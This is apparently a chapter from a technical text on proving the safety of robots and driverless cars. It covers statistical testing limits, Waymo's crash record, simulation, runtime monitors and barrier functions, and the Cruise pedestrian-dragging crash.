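BERT 2 broke its speed limit in about one test in five, so the researchers did not need many tests to find the fault. Testing also exercises the whole robot, including whatever a model leaves out. But engineers can test only some of the situations a robot will meet and must infer from those how often it will fail in the rest. The rarer the failures they want to rule out, the more trials they need. For fatal accidents, that is usually far more than a developer can run before putting the robot into service.

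### What a run of successes rules out

Suppose a robot has the same probability p of failing in every trial, and no trial affects another. The probability that it succeeds n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n successes and no failures, an engineer can reject any value of p that would make such a run very unlikely. At the usual standard of 95 per cent confidence, "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 5 per cent:

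(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation holds because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

Suppose a robot arm picks up 50 cups without dropping one. Solving (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.058, so the arm may still drop about one cup in 17. To show that it drops fewer than one in 1,000, an engineer would need about 3,000 successes in a row.

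The 95 per cent means that an arm with a failure rate above 5.8 per cent would pass this test less than 5 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that the arm is good enough. Calculating that probability also requires an estimate of how likely the arm was to be good enough before the test.

### Deaths per mile and failures per hour

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this bound to driverless cars. In 2013, American road traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

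The required distance grows if anyone dies during testing. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths, or about 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. Police-reported injuries occurred at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show that driverless cars have no higher an injury rate.

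Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, correctly calculated on a mailing list that a fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving at the same speed for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Jones meant this as an objection, but Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock were asking how anyone could justify allowing mass operation in the first place. A company that puts 100,000 cars on the road to find out whether they are safe exposes the public to the risk before it knows the answer.

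Aviation sets a stricter target for its most critical systems: less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this is not unreasonable, because a system that fails at that rate still has about a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the overall risk is higher. Showing by testing that one system meets the target would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one machine. Even 10,000 machines running continuously would need 34 years.

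### Why finding and fixing faults does not close the gap

Developers usually fix each fault they find in testing, so the program improves, and they may hope to predict its eventual reliability from the trend. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after programmers had removed the first bug, and on 0.08 per cent after they had removed the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet an aviation reliability target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

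Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system normally receives inputs slowly. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second and has little spare capacity. Butler and Finelli calculated that even if a system received one input a minute and engineers could test it a thousand times faster, the last bug in the same program would take 42 years to find.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing and repair bring diminishing returns because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In tests of one command-and-control system, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold from the 40th failure to the 130th, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years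 of running.

Another possible shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine the outputs by vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will rarely fail together. However, an input that is hard for one team to handle is often hard for the others, so every version may fail on the same input, such as a cyclist in front of a low sun. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could show that failures are independent at the reliability aviation requires.

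Engineers have not settled how to act on these arguments. IEC 61508 is a general standard for safety-related electronics. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of it highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at the standard's most demanding level, while another part states that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

### Adding what engineers already know

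A Bayesian estimate combines test results with a prior, which is a statement of how probable each failure rate was before the tests. The result is a new set of probabilities, called the posterior. Littlewood and Strigini derived a simple case for an observer who begins with no idea of the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the system runs for another t hours without one is:

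t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of surviving another thousand, but only about a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving another million. An observer can be highly confident of a million failure-free hours after so short a test only if they were nearly as confident before it.

That prior confidence needs evidence. For a driverless car, such evidence could come from a simple emergency-braking system that engineers have verified separately, or from a long operating record for very similar cars. Turning this evidence into a probability for every possible failure rate involves guesswork, and the guesses matter most when a test produces few failures or none.

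In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use conservative Bayesian inference. The engineer states only a limited prior belief, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than ε". Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the final claim.

Suppose the claim is that the death rate is below p, and the cars have driven n miles without a death. Let θ be the prior confidence that the rate is no higher than ε. The worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε, and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate barely above p, because cars that only just fail the requirement are the hardest to tell from good ones. The confidence after the test is then:

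θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Setting this to 95 per cent gives n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε). The table uses the human death rate for p and a hundredth of it for ε. Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10 and 90 per cent, and the other two follow from the formula.

| Prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than people | Miles without a death needed to show they are as safe as people |
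|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An engineer who is already 95 per cent sure that the cars meet the much harder goal needs no road testing to be 95 per cent sure that they meet the easier one. Prior evidence can therefore save hundreds of millions of miles of road testing, but the conclusion then depends on whether the engineer's initial confidence was justified. The method is conservative about everything except θ and the other beliefs the engineer supplies, and it never supports a claim stricter than ε, however far the cars drive.

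Once people have died, a conservative Bayesian method can require much more evidence than conventional statistics. After 43 deaths, showing with 95 per cent confidence that autonomous cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles with a conventional test, but 79 billion with the conservative method and 90 per cent prior confidence.

Assessments meant to be conservative can also turn out too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case prior for one question can give an over-optimistic answer to another. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found a similar problem with records that lack detail. Their example is a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. A log might show four wrong decisions in 50,000 without recording whether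 the monitor braked needlessly or missed a danger. Assessors who try to use such a log cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

### Trials that are not alike

The calculations so far assume that trials are independent and that the robot's working conditions and software stay the same. Robots regularly violate all of these assumptions.

The first assumption is that the trials are independent. If the arm picked up its 50 cups in five sessions of ten, and the lighting in each session determined whether all ten attempts succeeded or all ten failed, the engineer would have five independent results instead of 50, and the failure rate could be as high as 45 per cent instead of 5.8. Real trials are rarely so closely linked, but assuming independence can still be misleading, as BERT 2's repeated sensor readings showed. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated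 Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to tests that may be correlated. The assessor must then also state how confident he or she is that one failure makes the next more or less likely.

A robot's accident rate can differ between testing and use because conditions change, even if the robot does not. Suppose a delivery robot has one accident per million miles by day and ten by night. If a tenth of its test miles are at night, it averages 1.9 accidents per million miles. A customer who runs it at night for half its miles should expect an average of 5.5. Passers-by may also start to treat the robot differently, and a robot that can detect testing could behave differently afterwards. Engineers can correct for night driving because they can measure it, but they can't correct for these other changes unless they notice them.

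Strigini accepts that the assumption of unchanged conditions is normally wrong, but still finds the calculation useful because it gives a best case. If 10 million miles would not support a claim even if nothing had changed, the claim is too strong for a company whose cars, cities and software changed during those miles.

### What an update does to earlier miles

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strictest position on software updates. It requires test evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same version of the software, so testing must start again after each update. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm the new fault could do. Their warning is a reason to apply the rule even to an update that corrects a street name, though it seems too strict for such a small change.

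Zhao and colleagues offer a middle course. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show that it is as safe as people for an engineer who began with 90 per cent confidence in the harder goal. The further miles that version B needs depend on how sure the engineer is that B is no worse than A:

- If the engineer is certain, B needs no further miles.
- At 99 per cent confidence, B needs about 19 million miles without a death.
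- At 80 per cent, B needs about 170 million, more than twice what A needed.

The last figure arises because the engineer's original confidence concerned A. For B, the engineer has only a belief about how it compares with A, and leaves a 20 per cent chance that B is worse. The figure looks absurd because B appears to start with more evidence than A did.

A longer clean record for A can even increase the number of miles B needs to drive. An extremely long record is evidence that A is exceptionally safe, but under the worst prior, A can be that safe only if B is worse than A. Most engineers would not hold this prior, but it is consistent with their stated beliefs. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car is moved from one city to another.

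The engineer's confidence that B is no worse than A therefore matters a great deal, and it must come from something other than A's mileage. Engineers can often trace which functions a change to a conventional program affects, but they usually cannot do this after retraining a neural network. The two versions of OpenVLA-OFT showed that average performance can stay steady even when performance under particular conditions changes greatly.

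### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's *Safety Impact* reports that the company's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Of these, 92.1 million were in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

Waymo compares its cars' crash rates with those of all human-driven passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road in the same areas, excluding freeways. It takes the human crash rates from police records and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32 per cent that are not reported to the police. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

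The table shows crashes in which anyone was injured. The human figures are what average drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
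| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Overall, Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They had 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, about three compared with 58. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, but the size of the reduction is uncertain because there were so few crashes. If we take the human figure as exact, three crashes are consistent with a reduction of about 85 to 99 per cent.

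The pattern has also been fairly steady over time. In a peer-reviewed paper covering the first 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported a 96 per cent reduction in intersection injury crashes.

### How far to trust the comparison

Waymo chose the methods, so it matters whether other reasonable choices would change the result. The allowance for unreported crashes makes little difference, since the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent without it. The average for human drivers is an easy standard to beat because it includes drunk and tired drivers and people in old cars. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re, with Waymo's collaboration, therefore also compared Waymo's liability claims with those for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 86 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 90 per cent fewer for injury than these newer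 cars, so vehicle age explains little of the difference. There is no comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how far they drive.

Outsiders can check some of this, since Waymo publishes its data and must report its crashes to the federal regulator. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) used the public reports to compare the mix of crash types in driverless and human driving. Its results match Waymo's finding that intersection and single-vehicle crashes fell the most. But it does not use mileage, so it can't confirm how much crashes fell overall.

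Waymo's figures also leave out crashes in which nothing touches one of its cars. Police data treat human drivers the same way, so the comparison is fair, but neither figure counts a car that causes others to collide without being hit itself, or one that delays an ambulance, as a stationary Waymo car did during the San Francisco power cut. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues for a broader standard, under which a vehicle must meet a set of safety constraints that also specify who must find its safety acceptable. By that standard, a good average safety record would not excuse putting one group of people at greater risk.

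The miles support the claim that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes, and far fewer serious ones, than average human drivers on ordinary streets in these five cities. Waymo acknowledges that it does not yet have enough miles to judge fatal crashes, and does not report them separately. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over this distance, too few for a useful comparison. The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if nobody dies and the cars never change.

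The comparison also excludes freeways, from which California has since barred the company. The cities get little or no snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also raised the concern that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance.

Predicting results in a new city requires a further inference. Waymo points to its consistent results as it added airports and Atlanta. According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who began with no opinion of a method and has seen it succeed in all n previous cases should expect it to succeed in the next with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successful cities give 6/7, or about 86 per cent, for a sixth that resembles them. This estimate is rough because it ignores everything else known about the cars, but it shows why five successes cannot guarantee a sixth. The five cities are even weaker evidence about a snowy city.

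The total also provides little evidence about the software now running, because it combines the miles from all of Waymo's releases. The company had passed 220 million miles by March, according to Quartz, so it was driving roughly 17 million a month. A month without a serious-injury crash would be barely enough to show that a new release was safer than human drivers, who have about one such crash in 5 million miles. A month of driving could not show that the release was twice as dangerous as the last one, because the expected number of serious-injury crashes would rise only from about 0.2 to 0.4. Waymo uses separate tests and a safety case to approve releases, not the public record.

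### Choosing between two controllers after a few trials

Most robot developers have far less data than this. Chen and colleagues, for example, gave each controller ten trials of each task on real robot arms. Suppose controller A succeeds in eight trials out of ten and controller B in five. If the two were equally good, A would still lead by at least this much about 17 per cent of the time. If A succeeded in 40 trials out of 50 and B in 25, that probability would be below 1 per cent.

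Researchers can learn more from the same number of trials by pairing them. They put the cup in the same place under the same light and let each of the two controllers try once. Only the pairs in which one controller succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. If the controllers were equally good, the probability that a given one would win at least 10 of 12 such pairs would be 1.9 per cent.

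Checking the result during the trials and stopping once A is clearly ahead makes an ordinary statistical test unreliable, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced checks, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time does so about 19 per cent of the time.

Newer sequential tests allow researchers to check the results after every trial. One simple version keeps a score that starts at 1. Researchers multiply the score by 1.5 whenever A wins a split pair, and by 0.5 whenever B does. If A is no better than B, the score does not grow on average, and the probability that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Researchers can therefore stop when it reaches 20 and conclude that A is better, with the usual 5 per cent risk of error. Eight wins in a row are enough. Ten wins out of 12 leave the score at 14.4, so unless it had already reached 20,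 A would need one more win. The test requires this extra trial because it allows researchers to stop early.

A test that compares two controllers shows only which one does better in the conditions tested. The better controller may still fail one time in five, and moving the camera may change which one does better.

### Simulated trials and deliberate searches

Simulation lets developers run millions of trials without hurting anyone. If a safety monitor brakes during real driving and no accident follows, nobody can observe whether one would have happened without the braking, but simulation can answer that question. Salako and Muhammad describe how researchers use recorded data to reconstruct what would have happened, and caution that the answer depends on the researchers' model.

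Waymo has simulated its cars in reconstructions of fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, because the cars have driven too few real miles to measure how often they are involved in fatal crashes. But a collection of human crashes leaves out any situation that people handle easily and a driverless car does not.

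Developers can also make rare dangers more common in simulation and correct the results afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in one encounter in 10,000, and the car fails to stop for one such pedestrian in 100. The car then hits someone once in a million encounters, so a simulator that copied ordinary traffic would need 100 million encounters to produce about 100 collisions. If a pedestrian steps out in every simulated encounter, 10,000 encounters produce about as many. The developer then divides the simulated collision rate of 1 per cent by 10,000 to get the rate in ordinary traffic, one in a million.

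Simulation reduces the testing needed, but the calculated collision rate depends on how often pedestrians step out, which the developer cannot learn from the simulator. If the developer assumes that they step out once in 10,000 encounters and the real rate is once in 1,000, the car will hit people ten times as often as calculated. The calculation also depends on the simulated pedestrians, cameras and brakes behaving like real ones.

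Engineers can check this by running the same tests in the simulator and on the real robot. For any set of situations:

P(the robot fails) ≤ P(the simulation fails) + P(the simulation passes but the robot fails)

More simulated trials can make the estimate of the first term on the right as precise as needed, but only real trials can measure the second term, the probability that the simulation passes and the robot fails. If 300 paired tests produce no such case, the zero-failure bound limits the second term to 1 per cent, however many more simulations are run. Showing by counting alone that the second term is below one in a million would take 3 million real trials with no such case, and the simulator was meant to make testing on that scale unnecessary.

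Engineers have other reasons to trust a simulator. For example, they understand braking well enough to measure it at a few speeds and calculate the rest. They have much less basis for trusting a simulator's camera images in unfamiliar light or its simulated pedestrians on unfamiliar streets. BERT 2's simulator was wrong about something simpler, and the simulated robot dropped the table leg far more often than the real one did. A simulator that agrees well with reality on average can also be wrong in the rare cases that matter most, and some simulators can give different results when the same test is repeated.

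Some developers use an algorithm to search for failures instead of estimating how often they occur. The algorithm varies the simulated traffic, weather and timing, keeps the changes that bring the car closer to a collision, and repeats. This can expose in hours a fault that road testing might take years to reveal. However, the algorithm is just as likely to exploit a flaw in the simulator, such as a pedestrian who can accelerate faster than any person, so engineers have to check what it finds.

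A search for failures that finds none is hard to interpret, because failures may still occur in conditions that were not tested. If the search finds a collision that engineers can reproduce on a test track, the fault is certainly real. One such case disproves the claim that the car never hits a person, however many miles the car has driven. After repairing the software, the engineers must work out how much of the earlier evidence still applies to the new version.

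## How an unpredictable robot can be kept within limits while it runs

Engineers cannot test a robot in every situation, but they can fit it with a mechanism that responds to whatever situation arises. The robot mower's boundary circuit, for example, turns the mower round at the wire whatever its route. The same arrangement can confine a controller that nobody can predict, such as a neural network with billions of parameters. A runtime monitor checks each action the controller proposes, and if it detects a problem, a simpler action or controller, called the fallback, takes over. Engineers then have to verify the monitor and the fallback, and measure what the robot's motors and brakes can do, but they don't have to understand the controller.

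### One cycle of the monitor

Suppose a delivery robot is driving towards a person, and its monitor works in cycles of a tenth of a second. In each cycle:

1. The sensors measure the robot's speed and the gap between it and the person.
2. The controller proposes an action, such as carrying on at the same speed.
3. The monitor calculates the worst state the robot could be in one cycle later if it carried out that action.
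4. The monitor checks whether the fallback, which here is full braking, would still stop the robot in time from that state.
5. If it would, the motors carry out the proposed action. If not, the robot brakes.

If braking would work from the robot's starting state, every cycle leaves the robot either in a state from which braking would still work or already braking from such a state. This makes "braking would still work from here" an invariant, which engineers can prove in the way already described for other invariants. The proof does not depend on how the controller chooses its actions, so it holds even if the controller is learned, random or designed to cause a crash, as long as the controller cannot interfere with the monitor.

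Some fighter aircraft already carry an automatic system of this kind, described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). It monitors the terrain and the aircraft's path. If it predicts a crash into the ground, it takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

### How far away a robot must start to brake

Suppose the robot drives at v = 2 m/s, takes t = 0.2 seconds to react, and then brakes at a = 2 m/s². It travels 0.4 metres before it begins to brake and 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre while braking, so it needs 1.4 metres to stop. This takes 1.2 seconds. A person walking towards the robot at p = 1.6 m/s covers 1.92 metres in that time. If the sensors may overestimate the gap by e = 0.1 metres, the required separation is 1.4 + 1.92 + 0.1 = 3.42 metres. In general:

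S = vt + v²/(2a) + p(t + v/a) + e

If the measured gap is 4 metres and the controller proposes to continue at 2 m/s, the gap could shrink by 0.36 metres in the next cycle, to 3.64 metres. The monitor allows this. One cycle later, the same proposal could reduce the gap to 3.28 metres, so the monitor rejects it and the robot brakes.

The table shows how the required separation changes when one quantity changes and the others stay the same.

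| Change | Required separation |
|---|---|
| None | 3.42 m |
| The robot takes 0.4 s to react | 4.14 m |
| A wet floor halves the braking | 6.02 m |
| The person runs at 3 m/s | 5.10 m |
| The sensing error is 0.5 m | 3.82 m |
| The robot drives at 1 m/s | 1.67 m |

The guarantee fails if any of the assumed quantities is too optimistic. If the floor is wet but the monitor still uses 3.42 metres, the robot will be moving at more than 1 m/s when it hits the person, even if its sensors measure the gap perfectly. Even if the assumptions are right, the formula guarantees only that the robot will have stopped by the time the person reaches it, so a person who keeps walking will bump into it.

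A robot that needs 3.42 metres of separation will keep braking in a busy hospital corridor. At 0.5 m/s it would need slightly less than a metre, but its deliveries would take four times as long.

### Barrier functions

Full braking at the last moment is abrupt. A barrier function lets engineers restrict a robot's motion gradually instead. It is a formula h(x) that gives the safety margin in state x. The margin is positive when the robot is safely inside its limits and zero at the edge. In every cycle, the robot may take only actions that satisfy:

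dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but the permitted rate of shrinking falls as the margin does. A margin that starts at h(0) is therefore at least h(0)e^(−αt) after time t, so it never falls below zero.

Suppose h is the robot's distance from a wall, and the robot can set its speed v directly. Driving towards the wall reduces h by v every second, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at 2 m/s from 4 metres away, at 0.5 m/s from 1 metre, and at 5 cm/s from 10 centimetres. If the controller commands a higher speed, the filter reduces it. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes the usual method, which solves a small optimisation problem to find the smallest change to the command that keeps the robot safe.

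Real robots cannot set their speed instantly, so not every formula for the margin works. With α = 4, the same rule would allow 2 m/s at half a metre from the wall, although a robot that brakes at 2 m/s² needs a whole metre to stop. A better margin subtracts the braking distance:

h = d − v²/(2a)

where d is the distance to the wall. When this margin reaches zero, the condition requires braking at a, which the robot can do. (For simplicity, this leaves out the reaction time.) The choice of h therefore has to ensure that the robot always has an action that satisfies the condition.

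For an aircraft or a humanoid, nobody can write such a simple formula. Singletary and colleagues instead have the computer simulate a backup manoeuvre from the present state. The margin is the smallest value that h takes during the manoeuvre, provided that the manoeuvre ends in a condition the aircraft can hold. Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, uses a value V that satisfies:

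V(s) = min{h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}

The value V of a state is the smaller of the present margin and the best value the robot can reach with its next action. If V is positive, some course of action keeps the robot safe indefinitely. Li trained a neural network to estimate V from camera images and laser scans, because calculating it exactly takes too much computation for such a complex robot. Errors in the estimate can make the filter allow a dangerous action, so the proof no longer applies to the robot.

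### A pilot who tried to break the limits

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested their method on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. A human pilot acted as the unpredictable controller and deliberately tried to break the limits. The backup manoeuvre was a level turn through 180 degrees. The filter blended the two commands:

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−βh) while h is positive

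When the margin is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has almost full control. At the limit, λ is 1 and the aircraft flies only the backup manoeuvre. The constant β determines how late the filter intervenes.

In one of the 14 tests, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then to descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between the two. In another, the pilot repeatedly tried to bank across a virtual boundary, and the filter kept the aircraft flying parallel to it. The researchers counted all 14 tests as successes, although the force on the pilot sometimes exceeded the limit of 4 g by a fraction of a g. They attribute the excess to their simple model of how the aircraft responds to commands. The model also represents the aircraft as a point and leaves out wind.

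The filter reduced the pilot's freedom more than necessary. It intervened well before the aircraft reached the floor, and near the altitude limits the aircraft bounced up and down as the pilot's commands and the filter's corrections opposed each other. A stronger filter could reduce the bouncing, but it would leave the pilot with less control. The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests, which none of the limits prevented. Fourteen successes alone are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if the tests had been independent and alike, they would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent.

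### Humanoids and drones with filters

Li tested learned filters on a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.32 metres tall that weighs 35 kilograms. A simple program directed the robot to walk to a goal, and a bin stood close to the straight path. Li tested each filter on the same ten layouts, before and after further training on recordings from the real robot.

| Sensors used by the filter | Collisions in 10 trials, before further training | Collisions in 10 trials, after | Commands changed by the filter, after |
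|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| Camera | 8 | 5 | 42.5% |
| Laser scanner | 3 | 1 | 39.1% |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 31.5% |

The filters clearly helped, but one collision in ten trials is consistent with a true collision rate as high as 39 per cent. Li trained the filters to keep the robot at least 1 metre from obstacles. With both sensors, its closest approach averaged 0.68 metres, so it regularly came closer than the filters were meant to allow.

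The filters' effect on speed can be measured only in simulation, because the real robot never finished a trial without a filter. The simulated robot averaged 0.40 m/s without a filter and between 0.35 and 0.43 m/s with one, depending on the filter. These averages leave out the extra distance the robot walks on a detour. With the filter that used both sensors, the real robot completed eight of ten trials. Only one of the other two ended in a collision, so in the other the robot avoided the bin but still failed its task.

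*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tested a barrier function on a real humanoid while a user steered its right hand towards an obstacle. With suitable tuning, the barrier function kept the hand clear. In another set of three trials, the margin fell below zero every time, and the modelled shapes of the hand and the obstacle overlapped by up to 8 centimetres. A barrier function's guarantee holds exactly for the model, but on a real robot it also depends on tuning.

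Filtering a robot's actions can also fail to make it safer. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) studied small drones with learned controllers that keep them apart when satellite navigation is unreliable. A barrier function that filtered the drones' actions did not measurably improve safety. The researchers then gave the controllers a worst-case estimate of the drones' positions and let them choose their own actions, which cut near mid-air collisions by 90 per cent.

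The researchers explain that their barrier function looked only one step ahead, so it interrupted manoeuvres the controllers had learned to carry out over several steps. This is good evidence against overriding a capable controller with a short-sighted filter. But correcting what the controller senses does not independently limit what it does, so nothing stops the controller if it responds badly to the corrected positions. Engineers could use both methods and let the filter intervene only when a collision would otherwise be unavoidable.

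### People the monitor misses and warnings that come too late

A monitor can't protect a person whom the robot's sensors have missed. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* points out that some published filters for humanoids avoid this difficulty. One gets obstacle positions from an Apple Vision Pro headset instead of the robot's own sensors, and another assumes that the layout of the surroundings is already known. Such tests can show that a filter responds correctly to a known obstacle, but not that the robot would detect a child behind a sofa. Sensors made a large difference in Li's results, where the filter that used only the camera had five times as many collisions as the one that also used the laser scanner.

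A monitor that shares its sensors with the controller can miss whatever the controller misses. A separate sensor, such as a bumper switch or a second laser scanner, makes this less likely, though fog or glare may still affect both.

Delay is also dangerous. The laser scanner on Li's robot produced about seven scans a second, so its latest scan could be 0.14 seconds old. For the delivery robot in the stopping example, that delay alone would add half a metre to the required separation. *Can I join you?* (2026), which studies how humanoids move in a group, uses a filter with a barrier function that treats a remotely operated robot as stationary between updates. The paper therefore describes the filter as a safety intervention rather than a guarantee against collisions.

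Sometimes the monitor cannot calculate exactly when to act. Test pilots, for example, fly aggressive manoeuvres to measure how an aircraft behaves, so its behaviour is only partly known beforehand. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses simulated flights to calibrate a monitor that warns the pilot before a limit is broken. The warning is statistical, and its calibrated error rate may not hold if the real aircraft behaves differently from the simulated ones.

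### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed what followed from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it moved again and dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

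This second movement was a fallback. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software was designed to reduce risk after a collision by making the taxi either pull over out of traffic or stay where it was. The software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over. Cruise later reported that a mapping error had contributed, because the software did not recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane.

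The taxi had also reacted late. The pedestrian entered its lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, but the software sent its braking command only 0.25 seconds before. The investigators found that braking when she entered the lane would have avoided the collision, which Cruise described as unavoidable.

The software last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them. Remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that after a collision a taxi should wait briefly for remote staff to connect, and should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it.

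A cruder check probably prevented worse injuries. Her body resisted the taxi's motion and made a wheel spin, and the software stopped the taxi when it detected the wheel slip. Otherwise, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet. This check did not depend on recognising a person, so it still worked after the more sophisticated software had stopped tracking her.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles and changed it so that a taxi would stay still in the same circumstances. The company estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary road testing is unlikely to reveal a fault that rare. Engineers therefore need to test fallbacks deliberately, under the conditions of damage and confusion in which robots will use them.

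Koopman suggests that Cruise may have favoured pulling over because people had criticised its taxis for blocking traffic. Blocking traffic can be a serious problem. In 2025, for example, a stationary Waymo taxi delayed an ambulance. Cruise's software was pulling over to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman notes that the risk in this stopped state need not be minimal. Stopping in the road and pulling over are each dangerous in some circumstances, so the software has to distinguish between those circumstances.

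### Robots that fall when the power is cut

Leahy and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but cannot by itself determine how the car should respond. The car could brake earlier in future, drive only in less hazardous conditions, or stop. Engineers have to choose the fallback and verify it, and for some machines even stopping is complicated. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an underground mine-inspection drone that responds to a failure, such as losing its signal, by retracing its path and landing. To do this, it needs working motors and has to navigate without satellites.

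Humanoids have a similar problem because they stay upright by continually adjusting their joints and collapse if someone cuts the power. A wheeled robot on a level floor can usually stop and switch off its motors without falling over. An emergency stop button that removes the power would make a factory arm safe but could drop a humanoid onto a child. If a G1 toppled like a rigid pole of the same height, its head would hit the floor at about 6 m/s.

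It is safer for the robot to stop walking, kneel or sit down, and only then switch off. This requires power, working joints and a working balance program, and any of these may have failed. Engineers therefore need different fallbacks for different faults, and may have to accept that some faults will make the robot fall. If so, they could keep people further away. In the stopping example, adding the G1's height to the required separation would increase it from 3.42 to 4.74 metres, which is impractical in most homes.

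Li's filter changes only the robot's walking speed and direction. It doesn't address falling, and relies on the robot's own controller to keep its balance while carrying out the new command. The problem is becoming urgent. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to start working outside safety cages within 18 months, before the standards for them are ready.

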